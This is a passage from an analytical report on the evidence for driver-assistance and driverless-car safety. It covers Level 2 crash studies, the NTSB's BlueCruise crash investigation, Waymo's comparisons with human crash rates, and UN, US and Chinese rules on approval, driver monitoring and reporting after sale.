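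Emergency braking is normally ready on every trip, whereas drivers have to switch Level 2 on. In a study of General Motors cars that Cicchino cites, Super Cruise was never used in 28 per cent of the cars that had it. In the rest, drivers had it on for an average of 40 per cent of the motorway miles where it was available. Even if a system used that much halved crashes while it was on, a car's total motorway crashes would fall by only 20 per cent. The BMW result is compatible with a reduction of that size, and also with a small increase.

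Level 2 also has limited potential to prevent crashes. In 2021, only 6 per cent of police-reported US crashes were of the relevant types and happened on interstate highways. If drivers used Level 2 for half of their interstate driving, it could prevent at most about 3 per cent of all crashes, and emergency braking would prevent some of those anyway.

Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes and that people should think of it as a convenience feature. That is a reasonable default, but the study cannot rule out an effect. Its main analysis of lane departures included only 69 crashes of Rogues with ProPILOT Assist. The systems were also early designs from model years 2013 to 2019 that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

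Cicchino cites two other studies with similar findings. One found no meaningful difference in the relevant motorway crashes between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. The other adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the fact that drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are less common per mile. After this adjustment, the difference in crash rates with and without Autopilot was smaller than Tesla had reported.

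### What carmakers must report, and what is missing

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which automation was on. Under its Standing General Order, a Level 2 crash qualifies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash had at least one of these features:

- a death
- a person taken to hospital
- an airbag deployment
- a vehicle towed away
- a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user

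Because of the 30-second window, a crash still counts if the driver grabs the wheel just before impact. The window also brings in some crashes that happened well after the driver had taken over. A separate part of the order covers Levels 3 to 5 and, according to Waymo, requires operators to report even crashes with minor damage.

By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85 per cent of all those reported, according to the NTSB. Ford had reported 35, and nine carmakers had reported fewer than ten each. Part of the difference comes from how companies learn of crashes. Tesla listed data sent by the car as the source for 83 per cent of its reports. Ford's cars also sent data, but the data did not show whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later,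 when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

Level 2 is too common for the low counts to be complete. The NTSB cites a study in which 54 per cent of 2023 vehicles from nine large carmakers, not including Tesla, had automatic lane centring.

Even complete crash counts would not give crash rates, because the order does not require carmakers to report how far people drive with the system on. In an invented example, carmaker A's cars have 2,000 crashes in 4 billion miles of automated driving, and carmaker B's have 30 crashes in 20 million miles. A has about 67 times as many crashes, but its rate is 0.5 per million miles, compared with 1.5 for B. A fair comparison would also require data on which roads those miles were driven on.

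In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report miles driven with automation on. In 2026, the NTSB closed that recommendation as unfulfilled and replaced it with others on crash notification and data recording. These would give a better count of crashes, but they do not mention miles, so they would still not provide a crash rate.

### What the BlueCruise investigation found

Two of Ford's 35 reports concern the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station. The Honda ahead had stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit road, where it would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver reached it first and changed lanes in time. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit.

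The Ford's monitoring system warned its driver about looking away 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. This is where the driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 seconds |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The system rated the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because even a 0.2-second look at the road reset its timer. Each look at the screen was also within NHTSA's two-second guideline. But the NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, longer than the 12 seconds NHTSA allows for an entire task.

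Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. in Philadelphia, another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. It hit a stationary Hyundai, whose driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota. The Hyundai and Toyota drivers both died. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment.

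For the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's system recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road. But its only pre-crash photograph shows the driver holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in another Mach-E. When that person looked at a phone held there, the system classified them as looking through the windscreen.

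Important data were missing in both cases. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, although the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. In Philadelphia, the module saved only two seconds of data from before the impact, which was too little to show how long the Hyundai had been in clear view after another car just ahead of the Ford swerved around it. Neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on without help from Ford and a special tool from a supplier.

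### What one investigation can add

An investigation this detailed can reveal faults in the measures that larger studies use. Based on gaze data alone, the driver of the Philadelphia car would have been recorded as fully attentive for five seconds. Any study that infers attention from where a driver's eyes point, without checking what is in front of them, could contain the same error.

The investigation is less convincing about what the drivers would have done without automation. The NTSB attributes both crashes partly to overreliance on BlueCruise, but it interviewed neither Ford driver and inferred this from their behaviour. The San Antonio driver had told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". People also look at navigation screens when they steer themselves, and a drunk driver holding a phone at 72 mph might well have crashed without BlueCruise.

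The NTSB supports its view with naturalistic studies in which drivers looked away longer or did more secondary tasks with Level 2 on. Most of these studies make comparisons that the Utah study of commuters showed can exaggerate the effect of automation. The NTSB's conclusion about the monitoring system is much better supported, because the board could test that system directly.

### Human benchmarks for driverless taxis

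A driverless taxi uses automation for every mile and its operator knows the total mileage, but a comparable human crash rate is hard to find. The taxi's sensors detect even slight contact, whereas people often do not report a dented bumper. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, cites NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo gives 60 per cent in one place and 69.7 per cent in another.

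Naturalistic studies can give a fairer rate for minor crashes than police reports because their cameras record these crashes whether or not anyone calls the police. The 100-Car Study recorded 82 crashes, most of them never reported to police, or about 41 per million miles. The national police-reported rate in 2022 was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless taxi that had 20 crashes per million miles, counting minor ones, would therefore look about six times as dangerous as human drivers by the police figures but about half as dangerous by the 100-Car figures.

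Crash rates also depend on whether analysts count crashes or crashed vehicles, because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. The national police-reported rate is 1.9 per million miles for crashes and 3.3 for crashed vehicles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its taxis look about 1.7 times as bad as they are.

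The 100-Car drivers travelled on all kinds of roads around Washington, while driverless taxis work mostly in dense cities. In 2023, University of Michigan researchers made a closer comparison with Virginia Tech and Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company. They estimated roughly 65 crashes per million miles, including very minor ones, from about 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

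That benchmark suits a taxi service in San Francisco, but there is little reason to expect the same rate in Phoenix. Cruise also stood to benefit from a high human crash rate. Waymo notes that no public data on ride-hail drivers cover both crashes and miles across a wide range of outcomes, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure. The sample is also too small to estimate the rate of serious crashes. At the human rate that Waymo uses for San Francisco, 5.6 million miles would include only about two crashes with a serious injury or death.

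For more serious crashes, Waymo therefore uses police records. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates are crashed vehicles per million miles, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
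| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human rates come from the same areas and exclude freeways. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The human rate of serious crashes varies greatly by location, with 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. This correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. The other two rows are uncorrected, so they probably understate the human rate.

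A more serious objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. It shows how Waymo compares with existing traffic, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car needs a different comparison. Waymo cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, but the study did not limit the comparison to sober drivers.

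The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Some taxis also travel empty, so there are fewer people who could be injured. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer because an advantage due only to empty seats would not appear in the airbag figures.

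The benefit also varies by crash type. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected from the benchmark, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the mileage and identifies each crash report, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. When Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the count could rise. Three more serious crashes would still leave the count about 90 per cent below the benchmark.

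Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately with statistical significance. Its total is almost exactly the 272 million miles calculated above, but that calculation assumes no deaths and uses the death rate for all US roads. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that automation might cause.

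## How road evidence enters ratings, approvals and rules

Waymo's figures describe cars that already carry passengers. A carmaker's new feature has no crash record when regulators have to decide whether to allow it, and consumer groups may rate it soon afterwards. Road studies could inform the feature's design, approval, rating and monitoring after sale, but the rules seldom require a study of ordinary drivers at any of these steps.

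### Design: whether drivers understand the display

Carmakers are mostly free to choose how they test an interface during design. NHTSA's glance limits, which are based partly on the 100-Car recordings, are voluntary, and a carmaker can test an interface against them in a simulator.

Researchers have published a three-step procedure for testing the displays of automated cars. It covers five messages that NHTSA's 2017 guidance expects such a car to convey: that the automation is working, switched on, unavailable, faulty or asking the driver to take over. Testers first list every state the car can be in and every switch between levels of automation. At least two experts then check the display in each case against a checklist. Finally, at least 20 people with no ties to the company try the system without being told what the indicators mean.

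All 20 drivers tested have to pass. If only 85 per cent of all drivers understood the display, all 20 would pass about 4 per cent of the time (0.85^20), so a perfect result is good evidence that more than 85 per cent understand it. But if one driver in ten misread the display, all 20 would still pass about 12 per cent of the time, and that is a high error rate for a request to take over.

The procedure uses light traffic and takeover requests with no visible cause, so that drivers can respond only to the display. It does not measure how long drivers need to take over safely, or whether they would misuse the system or accept it. Simulators can help measure the time needed, but misuse develops over weeks of ordinary trips, so only long road studies can measure it well.

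### Approval: a test drive without ordinary drivers

In much of the world, an authority has to approve a new vehicle model before it goes on sale. Many countries apply common rules written at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and accept one another's approvals. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", its term for Level 2. Its original version took effect in September 2024. The regulation requires an audit of the carmaker's safety documents, track tests, a drive on public roads and monitoring after sale.

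The authority conducts or witnesses the public-road drive and chooses the route, time of day and conditions. The route must include difficult situations, such as tight bends and changing speed limits, and take the system close to its limits. The regulation sets no minimum distance. The drive excludes "safety critical and failure related scenarios" because they could endanger other people.

In a scripted road test of the car, an inspector can discover that the system misreads speed limits, but can't discover whether an owner will start eating at the wheel after two weeks of using it.

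The track tests include a stationary car in the lane and one revealed when the vehicle ahead moves aside. The carmaker declares the highest speed at which the system can avoid each car, and the authority tests that claim. Ford's decision that its system should not brake above 65 mph for vehicles it has never detected moving would therefore appear as a declared limit, but not necessarily as a failure.

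Carmakers may also submit simulations if they show that the results are credible. The regulation leaves them to justify how closely a simulation must match physical tests for its purpose.

### Monitoring whether the driver is engaged

Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver lets go of the wheel for more than five seconds, the car has to ask for hands on the wheel, though it may wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The latest permitted times for a driver who keeps looking away are listed below, with distances for the speed of the Ford in San Antonio.

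| Time looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | Intensify the warning, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control | 434 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 601 m |

The stationary Honda in San Antonio was in view for about 12 seconds. A driver who looked away the whole time would have received two warnings, but the car would not yet have had to tell the driver to take control.

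The regulation cites no study as the basis for these times. Most of the rear-end crashes that Victor and colleagues studied involved glances under two seconds, but those drivers had no automation to brake for them. Longer glances may be less dangerous with Level 2 on, but nobody has shown how much less.

The San Antonio driver repeatedly looked away from the road for less than two seconds at a time. Regulation 171 counts a look back at the road as re-engagement only if it lasts long enough for the situation, and at least 200 milliseconds. The driver's last look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds, exactly that minimum. Another clause requires carmakers to deal with "multiple subsequent short aversions of eye gaze or head posture", for instance by requiring a longer look at the road. That clause gives no figure, so the authority has to judge whether a timer like Ford's is good enough.

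Another gap concerns phones held in front of the windscreen, like the Philadelphia driver's. The carmaker specifies which areas are relevant to driving, and a driver who looks elsewhere counts as disengaged. The dashboard does not count as relevant, but the clause does not mention such a phone.

The audit also calls for "evidence of effectiveness of driver disengagement monitoring and warning strategy", but doesn't specify what kind, so a carmaker could offer months of recordings or a small simulator experiment. The authority also has to test some scenarios itself. These tests can show that a warning sounds on time, but not whether drivers learn to silence it without paying attention. UNECE acknowledges that current systems cannot directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered.

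### Rules that change faster than the evidence

Later versions of Regulation 171 let systems do more. According to records from GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, China's representative asked in January 2026 whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before they were amended. Norway's representative raised a similar question. The records are included in the *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

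The chair of the group drafting the changes, a Russian representative, replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. That explains why the text keeps changing, but it does not show that the earlier versions were safe. GRVA's chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation.

Norway also had reservations about the next version, the 02 series. It welcomed better driver monitoring, but warned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring Level 2 too close to full automation. Countries adopted the 02 series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026), only 21 months after the original regulation came into force.

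A further proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars approved under the previous version, the 01 series, omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. In May, the Chinese expert said that this category did not fit China's road classes, the French expert said it was meant only for the 02 series, and the Norwegian expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. The working party amended the proposal and sent it for a vote in November 2026. The Super Cruise recordings from Boston could inform that debate because they show how drivers respond when a hands-free system asks them to steer. However, they cover only 14 drivers and one model of car, which is too little to establish what speed or type of road is safe.

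### Cars that drive themselves

In June 2026, countries adopted two sets of rules for Level 3 to 5 automation. One is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, it has the same technical requirements, but each country must write it into its own law. It can therefore also work in countries such as the US, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

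The UN regulation, expected to be number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the UN rules on automated driving rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that carmakers must also show that their simulations, track tests and real-world tests are credible, and must fit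 vehicles with equipment that records safety data.

This approach makes sense because no carmaker could drive hundreds of millions of miles with every new system before selling it. It also means some of the evidence will arrive only after the public has been exposed to the risk. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but regards them as a starting point, not as proof that the technology is safe.

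AUTOCRYPT describes the required standard as being at least as safe as a competent human driver. This standard is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk and sleepy drivers, but it is harder to measure because crash databases do not separate competent drivers from the rest.

According to AUTOCRYPT, the rules also require a car that relies on a person as backup to check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state. The Super Cruise recordings suggest that checking for hands on the wheel would not be enough, because drivers took longer to return their attention to driving than to put their hands back on the wheel.

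### Ratings

Rating programmes can demand more than the law. When Euro NCAP first graded assisted driving, in 2020, it scored how much each system helped and how well it kept the driver engaged, then counted only the lower score. A carmaker gained nothing by improving the steering if the engagement score stayed low. The Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for assistance and 36 for engagement, so 36 counted. The grade also included a separate score for emergency backup.

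Euro NCAP's 2026 star ratings also cover driver monitoring and the layout of controls. They reward separate physical controls for basic functions such as indicators, wipers, hazard lights and the horn. Road evidence supports including indicators and wipers, which were among the most frequently used controls in Harms and colleagues' study of Dutch drivers.

Euro NCAP's monitoring criteria have also included short glances away from the road that total ten seconds within a 30-second period. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver's short glances away exceeded that total, so a system meeting the criterion should have warned the driver.

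In the US, IIHS rates the safeguards on partial automation. It wants systems to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate their warnings quickly, and slow the car if the driver does not respond. The system should also not work when the driver is unbelted or has turned off emergency braking. In its first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including BlueCruise in the Mach-E, and none good.

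The Volvo trials that IIHS ran with MIT support checking more than whether drivers' hands are on the wheel, since the group with the most insistent steering-wheel warnings was also the most distracted. But the trials cannot show how many crashes a good rating would prevent. IIHS assesses the safeguards as designed, and neither programme requires a field study of the cars it rates.

### What carmakers report after sale

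Once a Level 2 system is on sale, Regulation 171 requires carmakers to set up a monitoring programme that provides evidence of its safety "to the extent feasible". They have to notify the authority of serious crashes as soon as practical, investigate whether the system contributed, and report at least once a year. These requirements differ from the US crash-reporting order in several ways:

| | Regulation 171 | US order for Level 2 |
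|---|---|---|
| When the system must have been on | At the crash or in the 5 seconds before | In the 30 seconds before |
| Crashes covered | Injury needing medical help, or airbags or similar devices deployed | Death, hospital treatment, airbags, or a vulnerable road user involved (towing alone stopped counting in June 2025) |
| Distance driven with the system on | Reported yearly | Not reported |

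An approval authority can therefore calculate a crash rate, which US regulators cannot do from their own reports. But the required table excludes crashes with the system switched off and has no breakdown by road type. Without both, the authority cannot tell whether a low rate is due to the system or to the easy motorways where people use it.

The yearly report must also count the times a car began an emergency stop because its driver did not respond. It does not have to count ordinary attention warnings, though the authority and carmaker can agree to add them. In Utah, the rate of these warnings roughly doubled over five weeks, so counting them could reveal changes in behaviour long before there were enough crashes to analyse.

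Both systems depend partly on the carmaker finding out about a crash. Regulation 171 covers crashes that the carmaker "becomes aware of", and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum. Authorities can ask about crashes they hear of from other sources. In 2025, countries agreed by 41 votes to none to add guidance on sharing reports of incidents and remedies through a common platform, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025). This could help an authority notice a fault that has appeared in only one or two crashes in its own country.

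### When an update changes the feature

A carmaker can update the warnings, steering or speed limits of a car it has already sold. If all the drivers in NHTSA's Daisy study stayed for 18 months and every model got a major update each quarter, the study would cover six versions of each of six models, with about 60,000 miles per version. At SHRP 2's rate, each version would have about five near-crashes, only one or two of them with Level 2 on.

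Regulation 171 deals with software changes mainly by tracking versions. Carmakers must identify the software relevant to approval and notify the authority of changes to the approved type. The authority can accept a change based on documents, or require more tests or a new approval. When a significant change affects the yearly figures, the carmaker must report results from before and after the change separately.

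Researchers would benefit if they could see the reports, but an update can also affect drivers' behaviour in ways that crash counts will not show. After Volvo's 2018 update, for example, drivers let go of the wheel for shorter periods but spent more time on other activities, though the software may not have been the only cause.

Comparisons between carmakers date quickly too. *Level 2 Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an inventory of Level 2 interfaces, found that companies' approaches varied, and its compilers intended to update it continuously. Because designs differ, an average across all Level 2 cars may not describe any car a driver can buy.

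Findings about people should stay valid longer than findings about a particular software version. A driver who is looking down cannot see the road, whatever software the car runs. But a result such as an average of 2.4 seconds to resume steering depends on the display and the warning, so it needs checking again when either changes.

### The United States

US carmakers do not need approval before selling a Level 2 system, and no federal performance standard covers its driver monitoring. The NTSB (2026) described the changes it wants in letters sent in April, after the BlueCruise investigation.

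The NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that warns when short glances away from the road add up over time, and that can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the driver's line of sight. Both requests come directly from the two crashes and are more specific than the original Regulation 171. The NTSB also wants new Level 2 cars to notify the carmaker of reportable crashes and to record when the system was available and what warnings it gave.

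The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds that reflect what a system can handle. It asked Ford to require that emergency braking be on whenever BlueCruise is, and to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set the system. The NTSB requested replies within 90 days, but it cannot force any of the recipients to comply. A binding standard would require NHTSA to write a new rule.

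In January, NHTSA (2026) sought public comments on the draft global technical regulation for higher levels of automation to help form the US position, including how the draft might relate to future domestic action. The US representative told the UN working party that her country was proud of the work, but adopting the global rules did not by itself change what carmakers must do in the US.

### China

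China is writing its own rules for what it calls combined driver assistance, which corresponds to Level 2. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard that would require monitoring of drivers' hands and eyes and is intended to apply from 2027. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while developing the standard.

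China's representative described national rules for higher levels of automation that are based on the UN draft but with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Detailed tests make it easier to treat companies alike and to check claims independently. The UN approach adapts better to new designs, but relies more on the skill of the authority assessing each safety case.

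China also has stricter controls on updates. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to file software updates with the government before releasing them. These filings record what changed, but not how drivers respond.

### Fleet data and who can check it

Carmakers have a strong case for using data from customers' cars. If 100,000 cars each covered 3,000 miles a year with a Level 2 system on, they would take about 11 months to drive the 272 million miles needed to show a lower death rate, provided nobody died. The Daisy drivers would need well over a century. The carmaker also knows which software each car was running and whether the system was on, which police could not establish in either BlueCruise crash.

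The miles a carmaker reports are useful only with a fair comparison, and the company chooses what to publish. Researchers could adjust Tesla's Autopilot crash rates for road type only because they had outside data on crash rates by road type. If a carmaker reported that its drivers were paying more attention after an update, outsiders would have no independent record of where those drivers were looking.

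Regulation 171 gives officials, but not the public, access to some of this material. A carmaker can keep its confidential safety analysis on its own premises if the authority can inspect it during approval. The carmaker must preserve the analysis for ten years after production ends. The rules on yearly reports do not require anyone to publish the reports.

Carmakers have legitimate reasons to keep some data private, because video and location records can identify drivers and detailed logs can reveal how a system works. Crash counts and miles driven, broken down by road type and software version, would reveal much less. Waymo already publishes its mileage and identifies its crash reports. For measures that depend on video, such as glances, an independent team could analyse a random sample on the carmaker's own computers and publish only the totals.
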